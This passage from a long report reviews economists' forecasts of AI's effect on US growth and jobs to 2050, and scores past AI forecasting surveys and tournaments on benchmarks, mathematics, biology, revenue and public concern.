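| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
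| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The overall forecast of 2.5% growth already includes a contribution from AI. For the years to 2030, economists expected growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow (39% likely), 2.6% if it is moderate (47%) and 3.3% if it is rapid (14%). The average of these, weighted by probability, is about 2.5%, so they expect progress beyond the slow scenario to add about half a percentage point to growth. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison were lower, at around 2%.

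### What one point of growth is worth

Small differences in growth add up over decades. At 2.5% a year the economy doubles in 28 years, and at 3.5% it doubles in 20. Over the 25 years to 2050, steady growth of 2.5% multiplies output by 1.85, to $43.7 trillion after inflation. Growth that starts at 3.3% and rises to 3.5% multiplies it by about 2.3, to $54.7 trillion, which is 25% more. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares this difference to the gap between American output in 2016 and today.

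The $54.7 trillion could be much too low even if the economists' forecasts are right. They forecast growth only for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, and Karger and colleagues filled in the 15 years between with a straight line. One economist wrote that AI should raise growth most while industries are adopting it, and that growth should fall back once they are saturated. If that boom came in the 2030s, it would fall between the two forecast periods, and the straight line would leave it out.

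The AI experts expected faster growth if AI progress is rapid, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. No group's median forecast was close to the 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

### Why economists expect so little

In their written explanations, the economists most often said that new technologies take a long time to raise productivity, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which each took decades. Some added that gains would be uneven, because human labour would remain a bottleneck in part of the economy. Others thought that power plants, chips and data centres would take too long to build to allow explosive growth.

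Demography also holds down the forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expected output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, half a point faster than total output. A fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62.6% to 55% over 25 years, or 0.5% a year, would roughly account for the difference. Economists also mentioned falling immigration, trade wars and climate change.

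These reasons explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. In the rapid scenario, by 2050 firms have had about 20 years to adopt AI that outperforms people at most tasks, roughly as long as the personal computer took to spread. Yet the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s is only 0.2 percentage points higher than for the late 2020s. Lags alone can't explain so small a difference unless a boom has already ended by then.

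### The task-based formula

A common way to estimate AI's effect on productivity treats the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some of them cheaper, then approximately:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

For example, if AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all tasks by a fifth, it saves 2% of all costs, and the same resources produce about 2% more.

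The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using evidence on the AI of that time. He estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that doing so would save about 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, or 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over the decade, or around 0.07 percentage points a year. Others who used similar methods but assumed wider use of AI got much larger estimates. Karger and colleagues cite one of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year and another of 0.5 to 1.3.

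Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low for a ten-year forecast. In the St. Louis Fed's survey for the first quarter of 2026, American workers reported that AI was saving them 2.2% of all work hours, and they were probably using it in about 5.5% of hours. Without AI, every 100 hours of work would have taken 102.2, and the work they used AI for would have taken 7.7 of those hours (7.5%) instead of 5.5, so AI cut the time for that work by 29%. Labour accounts for about 55.5% of costs, so the total cost saving on that work is 16%. The table applies the same saving to the economists' forecasts of AI use in 2030 (10.1% of work hours overall, and 24.2% with rapid progress).

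| | Share of work affected | Cost saving | Gain in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast for the ten years from 2024 | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Survey answers, early 2026 | 7.5% | 16% | 1.2% |
| Economists' overall forecast of AI use, 2030 | 13.6% | 16% | 2.2% |
| Their forecast of AI use with rapid progress, 2030 | 30.9% | 16% | 4.9% |

On these inputs, by early 2026 AI had already raised productivity nearly twice as much as Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. About 0.3 percentage points of that gain came in the last year. But the survey relies on workers' own estimates, and faster work does not always lead to more output, as in Chen and Stratton's firms. The calculation also leaves out what firms pay for AI, which would lower the gain, and any benefit from new products or faster science, which would raise it.

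The economists' productivity forecasts are close to what the formula gives for the amount of AI use they expect. They started from an estimate that people used AI in 3.35% of work hours in 2024. By the formula, a rise to 10.1% by 2030 would add about 0.3 points a year to productivity growth, and they forecast an extra 0.2. With rapid progress the formula gives 0.8 points, and they forecast 1.0. Their growth forecasts are therefore modest largely because they expect modest use. Even if AI outdoes people at most tasks, they expect people to use it in only a quarter of their working hours. Growth could still be enormous at that level of use if AI worked mostly unattended, because the survey would not count those hours. Judging by their growth forecasts, few of the economists seem to have had this in mind.

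### Models of explosive growth

Some economists have studied what would happen if AI could replace human labour altogether. Today, production takes both machines and workers. If capital earns about 45% of income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by about 36%, and each further doubling of output takes a larger increase in machines. If AI and robots could do all human work, the machines would also supply the labour, so doubling them would double output.

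Growth then depends on how fast the economy can build machines. Suppose a fully automated economy invests 30% of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and every $3 of machines produces $1 of output a year. It grows by 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5% a year, with no shortage of workers to slow it down. If better designs double the output of each machine, growth rises to 15%. Another doubling raises it to 35%.

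If AI automates research, a larger economy can run more of it, which leads to better machines and a still larger economy, so the growth rate keeps rising. In a 2023 review of models of this feedback, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that it can, in theory, make growth accelerate without limit. In 2021 Davidson discussed growth of around 30% a year. In 2024 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. They listed regulation and physical limits among the obstacles that could prevent it.

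One of the superforecasters in the survey holds such a view and explained it in a blog post, *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The blogger's median forecast was 32% annual growth from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply American output about 260-fold. The blogger argues that human-level AI has the same effect as very rapid population growth, and that factories can expand by well over 20% a year. The blogger was surprised that other respondents did not seem to have considered this model.

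The two approaches differ mainly on whether people will remain necessary for an important part of the work. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, AI does a share f of them at no cost, and people move to the rest. Output can then rise to at most 1/(1 − f) times its earlier level, which is 2 times if AI does half of the tasks, 10 times if it does 90%, and 100 times if it does 99%. Output stays limited as long as people must do any of the tasks.

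However, this is not enough to justify a forecast of 3.5% growth, because a tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year. The economists' rapid scenario ends with an economy 25% larger than in their overall forecast. By this formula, AI would produce that gain by taking over only a fifth of the remaining human work. Economists who accept the rapid scenario must therefore believe that people will keep doing most of the work that AI could do, perhaps because of laws, customers' preferences or slow-moving firms.

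They may be right, since so far AI saves only about 2% of working hours. The blogger replies that the usual models of diffusion stop being relevant once AI can set up new companies and do most of the work in them, because such companies would not need to reorganise or hire. Evidence from existing firms is little help in judging this claim, because those firms have human workforces to reorganise.

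### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues also measured how much of economists' disagreement about growth comes from different expectations of AI, and how much from different views of its effects. Differences between economists who assumed the same scenario made up 16.1% of the total variation in their forecasts for 2030. Differences in how likely they thought the scenarios were made up only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The result contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

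The result depends on how well the scenarios get people to imagine the same AI. In this analysis, Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who imagined quite different AI could fall into the same group. They acknowledge that some of the disagreement they classify as economic may be about AI, though they think the effect is small.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but not over the next 20 years, so the analysis could misclassify much of the disagreement in the 2050 forecasts. One respondent might expect progress to stop in 2030 while another expects superintelligence by 2035, and the analysis would count their disagreement as economic. The blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either moderate or rapid progress, so the choice of scenario made little difference to that forecast.

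### Three fixed scenarios

Respondents also had to fit their expectations into one of three scenarios. One critic of LEAP, which uses the same scenarios, thought even the slow one assumed too much progress. It includes household robots, and forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect reliable ones until mid-2032. With no lower option, respondents may have treated the slow scenario as a minimum. But Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes.

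By December 2026 the bigger problem with the scenarios is that AI has advanced unevenly. In the slow scenario AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, but in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the moderate scenario driverless taxis go anywhere, but California has barred Waymo's from its freeways. A forecaster who expects software to be brilliant but robots to remain clumsy has no scenario that clearly fits. Many respondents who departed from the scenarios expected this combination, which matters for growth because many of the remaining bottlenecks would then be physical.

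Another difficulty is how the question asks about probability. LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for the world, and the average expert expected 23% to do so. LEAP's first report misstated this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the best match. Similarly, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote could think her chance of winning is much higher than 55%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers complained.

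The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, welcomed the correction but thought it could not fix the answers, because nobody knows which question the respondents thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute's researchers replied that they ask about a future panel so that they can score the answers later, and that the mistake barely affected the report's main findings. Both points seem fair.

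Karger and colleagues asked a better question, which was how likely each scenario was to be the one a panel of experts in 2030 chose most often. This differs slightly from asking how likely each scenario is, because the answer also depends partly on how far a respondent trusts the panel. Suppose an economist thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance of happening, and that the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether it happens or not. The economist's correct answer is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. Few respondents probably reasoned like this, but the 14% is still not a precise measure of what economists believe about AI.

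The people who responded may also be unusual. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Only two economists in the final sample came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and location changed them little, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for how much people already believed in AI. The blogger suspects that employees of AI companies who expect enormous changes were too busy to take part.

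### What the forecasts imply for jobs

Economists expect AI to shrink the labour force much more than it raises unemployment. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it leaves out those who stop looking or retire early. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 59.2% in the slow scenario. With about 270 million American adults, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs.

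The economists gave wide 80% intervals for labour force participation in 2050 under the rapid scenario, typically from 45.5% to 61%. Combining all their answers gives about a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in that scenario, a lower share than any in modern American records.

The economists' forecasts of which jobs will shrink are less conventional. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect blue-collar work to shrink most, from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while white-collar work stays at about 20% and care and service work grows from 46% to 57%. For the years to 2030, they expect growth in health and personal care and decline among clerks and machine operators. Their forecasts for particular occupations are not clearly related to a standard measure of how many of an occupation's tasks language models can speed up. Either they think that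 measure is a poor guide to employment, or they did not think much about it. The blue-collar forecast depends on progress in robotics, which has been slower than in software.

Economists and the public disagree more about remedies than about forecasts. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for displaced workers, which they thought would add one percentage point to labour force participation by 2030 in a rapid scenario. Only 14% of economists supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public.

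### Jobs and output up to December 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. More than three of those years remain, but American unemployment has been falling. It was 4.6% in November 2025, while the survey was running, according to Fox Business' *US added 64K jobs in November after losing 105K in October*, and 4.0% a year later. Reaching even 10% would now mean about 17 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026.

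Labour force figures are less reassuring. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026) reports that 61.8% of adults were in the labour force in November, and that it had lost about 1.04 million people in a year. Economists expected the share to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.0% at the start of 2030, and half of that fall has happened in less than two years.

The official data do not show why people left the labour force, but AI is probably not the main cause. The usual explanations are retirements and tighter immigration, both of which would shrink the labour force without raising unemployment. If AI were driving many people to give up looking for work, the number of people outside the labour force who want a job should be rising. It fell by 547,000 in November, though one month's figure is weak evidence.

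U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 but added an average of 70,000 a month over the year, up from 9,700 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects the average to drop to 50,000 in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do and partly because of higher interest rates. A drop to that level would therefore not show that AI was responsible.

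Companies have attributed few layoffs to AI so far. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is 0.12% of today's labour force. The count could overstate AI's effect on jobs, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It could also understate the effect, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

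For now, building AI may be creating more jobs than using it destroys. Goldman estimates that construction employment connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Data-centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). That is about 0.35% of American output, so the increase added somewhat under 0.2 percentage points to growth in spending, before adjusting for inflation. This boost comes from investment, not higher productivity, and will fade when construction stops growing, whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful.

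The strongest evidence that AI is already displacing workers is about young workers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw little change. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would be consistent with firms keeping a smaller, experienced staff.

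A Danish study from the same year casts doubt on the explanation. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers, but firms that had adopted AI did not cut back noticeably more than firms that had not. If AI were replacing beginners, the adopters should have cut back first. Something else may have affected the same occupations at the same time, such as a general fall in demand for their work. Firms may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case the decline would not depend on whether a firm already used AI.

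Broader studies have found little effect. Research cited by Karger and colleagues shows that the mix of occupations in the United States has been fairly stable. Employment in the most exposed sectors has lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. These studies mostly use data from before the models of 2026, and no American study comparable to the Danish one covers young workers in every exposed occupation. Chen and Stratton's study comes closest, but it could not rule out a sizeable fall in the number of engineers.

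## How surveys and tournaments have done

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth and jobs are for 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet, but many shorter-range predictions about AI can now be checked. The errors depend heavily on the kind of question. Forecasters expected progress in mathematics and biology to come years later than it did, were roughly right about most benchmarks a year ahead, and expected driverless taxis and public concern to grow faster than they did.

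### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

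Four of these were about AI. Three asked how well language models would score on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group put on what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

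| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% gets a score of 0.84, which is hardly better.

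How much this counts against the superforecasters depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the experts' probabilities imply a 1-in-500 chance of the combination and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000, a ratio of 65. If the four are really one outcome, the averages favour the experts by a factor of only about 2.5. The true figure is probably closer to 2.5, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four.

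The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

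The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which may be one reason the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

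Some of the tournament's AI questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Benchmarks a year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. In a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, with short timelines. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Many of the questions tracked progress toward the kind of future described in the scenario *AI 2027*.

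The last column of the table shows how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. Only about a third of respondents gave intervals.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
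| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. This is encouraging, but it is based on only five results.

Some of the survey's accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before the announcement had a median around 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were around 10% too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because the two errors offset each other.

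The forecasts were far off only on Cybench. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI thinks some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny.

The AI Futures Project's survey of benchmark forecasts can't be used to determine whose timelines are right. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, taken naively, the results put the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the respondents' median. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was well within chance. A person can also expect the same scores as everybody else but think they are weaker evidence that human-level AI is near.

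The project's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They most outperformed other respondents on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. So they did not do well simply by making high forecasts on every question, though Kokotajlo's and Larsen's forecasts for RE-Bench were too high.

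The LEAP panel's forecast for FrontierMath was less accurate than that of the AI Digest's respondents, even though the panel answered about six months later. In mid-2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert expected a score of 31% by the end of the year, while the AI Digest's respondents had said 40%. LEAP's experts saw a best score of 19% when they answered, and it had risen to 29% by August.

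The panel also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. Its median forecast for 2026 was 14%, and GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. The difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% meant solving five problems out of 15, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's blog pointed out.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In August and September 2025 the LEAP panel made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more.

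AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems within a year. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, followed in November.

The Clay Institute does not accept a solution until two years after publication, so a forecaster who took this rule seriously would have read "by 2030" as "published by the end of 2028". A 20% chance spread evenly from the survey to that date comes to between 6% and 7% for the first year. The rule therefore explains only part of the experts' error.

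Experts who gave low probabilities pointed out how rarely anyone solves these problems, and thought the solutions would need new concepts, which current kinds of AI could not invent. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and its collaborators were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about which problem would be solved and only a few months off on the date, but another company solved it first.

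People much closer to the work were also surprised. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September, a week before the announcement. The researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10% chance, even after the first solution, that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. In October OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that he had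 never expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

The official scoring may still reward forecasters who were wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains that he gave 2% almost entirely because of the two-year rule. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", so Mayland will score better on it than an expert who said 10%. An expert who said 0% because they thought AI could not do creative mathematics will score best of all. The 2030 question is uncertain, since the Clay Institute took more than seven years to award its first prize.

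Two further conditions could complicate the Riemann proof. Five mathematicians would have to agree that AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI", and mathematicians are checking a rival 900-page proof written without AI. The Clay Institute also has to decide how to treat AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Navier–Stokes is simpler, because the mathematicians working on a rival solution also used AI.

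### Biology

The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, respondents gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, and that happened too. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the high rating by giving real help to people with only basic training.

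Specialists made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

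The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI had reached that level on the test by then. Most participants did not expect it to, but it did so within months of the survey, so the higher figure applies.

Forecasters have also predicted how much AI helps people in practice, which test scores don't measure directly. In 2025 an organisation called Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, which suggests that AI had helped less than they feared. The superforecasters'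 caution therefore improved their accuracy in this case, although it had reduced it on the benchmarks in 2022.

### Revenue, and Patel's remark

The AI Digest's respondents made their worst forecast about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained it.

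Two mistakes of about equal size produced this error. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies were earning about $6.4 billion by that December. This alone made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.4. The median answer also implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, but it grew 4.8-fold, which added another factor of 1.4. Extending the trend would not have corrected the second mistake, because revenue had grown only about 3.2-fold in 2024, by Todd's figures.

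Measured in time, the revenue and Cybench forecasts missed by only a little. At 2025's rate of growth, revenue passed $16 billion around the beginning of August, five months ahead of the forecast. If Cybench scores rose steadily, they also passed their forecast about five months early. The result forecast for the virologists' test came more than five years early.

Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The AI Digest's benchmark results fit the first claim well. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports the second too, but sees revenue as a possible counterexample, since it grew faster than even the survey's unusually bullish respondents expected.

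Whether the second half of Patel's remark is true depends on how one measures usefulness. It is false if measured by revenue, assuming customers pay for AI because it is useful to them. But the share of work hours in which Americans use AI seems to be growing only about as fast as LEAP's experts expected. Those experts have long timelines, so this is what the remark predicts. Driverless taxis have spread more slowly than the experts expected.

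Revenue and hours can diverge if a small number of heavy users, such as programmers, account for most of the spending. Patel therefore seems right about how widely AI is useful but wrong about how much its best customers will pay.

### Ten predictions for 2026

AI Digest's 2026 survey closed to new forecasts on 25 January, and its questions resolve at the end of December. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts in January and has already scored some of them. Those results give an early idea of how the year has gone.

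Cotra had made the same mistake about 2025 as everyone else, predicting revenue of about $17 billion. Her median forecast in Planned Obsolescence for December 2026 was $110 billion a year for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and OpenAI's November sales, both annualized, already total about $118 billion without xAI. The result will probably be somewhat above her median and well inside her range.

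Cotra expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169. The AI Futures Project's August estimate was 161, and if the index rises 15 points a year, it will end December just under 167. It will be higher if the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic has spread to the best public models.

Cotra also chose ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five fields. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing each harder one. She scored them on 13 August with help from two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The table adds later developments in mathematics.

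| Field | Easier task (80%) | Result | Harder task (20%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done by June | Play the new card game Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player | Not done by August |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Nowhere near |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close in August | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done by August |
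| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that people buy | Probably done | Make a game as good as some of Cotra's favourites | Not done by August |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done in July | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Done by September |

By August, AI's progress in mathematics was already well ahead of Cotra's expectations. Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Cotra still called the harder prediction ambiguous, because critics doubted that AI could explain its results well enough to write the paper. That doubt is hard to maintain after the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI released with a written account as well as computer code.

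The two models gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable's was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anybody reporting it, and Sol's was that it had not happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Every component seemed to be within AI's reach, but she could not find an example, and she thought it might take more setup and computing than anyone would want to pay for. People would gladly pay for an AI to organise a wedding, and Cotra was sure she would have heard if one had. She attributed the lack of an example to AI's poor reliability and judgement. In late November, Understanding AI was still using wedding planning as its example of a task that might be hard for AI.

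The video predictions are not clearly closer to coming true. A short film made with AI, *Thanksgiving Day*, won a festival's public vote in 2026, according to the State of AI Report's scorecard. But Cotra's test requires the AI to make the whole film from a single paragraph.

If the party and the four-minute film both count by the end of the year and nothing else changes, Cotra's Brier score over the ten predictions will be 0.10. If neither counts, it will be 0.22. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% predictions are exactly right on average would expect 0.16, so Cotra's forecasts look well judged overall. The individual errors are more informative. AI completed one of the hardest tasks on the list months before the deadline, but it may not manage the party, a job many parents do every year, by the end of the year.

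Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones between 30% and 50% faster than she had predicted. But she warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. She had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and there is no sign of that yet.

### Public concern, deals and politics

The AI Digest's respondents expected the public to pay much more attention to AI than it did. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and fears about safety to raise the share.

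That may have been a matter of timing. By 2026 opposition to data centres had become an issue in American election campaigns, and critics of the projects had won primaries. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, had predicted that such opposition would sway some of the year's elections. The report came out before the November vote, so it graded the forecast as partly right.

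The report has made predictions for the following year since 2018, and it grades them publicly. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is 48% fully right, or 57% if a partly right forecast counts as half. Two of the ten forecasts made in 2025 were fully right, the lowest share of any year.

A hit rate means little unless we know how likely the events were. The report argues, fairly, that many of its predictions were about unusual events, and that anyone could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. But the predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can check whether they were overconfident. The forecasters also judge their own predictions, though they publish a reason for every verdict.

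Their record up to the 2024 report suggests that hardware, investment and geopolitics are the hardest subjects to forecast. With half credit for partly right forecasts, they scored 75% on companies, products and adoption, and 63% on research, but only 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four forecasts each, so luck could account for much of the gap.

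Many of the failed predictions were wrong about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They marked this wrong a year later, but it has since come true. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was wrong for 2019 but largely right by 2022. Other predictions were right about the trend but wrong about the company, as was Hassabis's prediction about Navier–Stokes.

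### Errors by kind of question

In the table, "too slow" means that events moved faster than the forecast, and "too fast" means that they moved more slowly.

| Kind of question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
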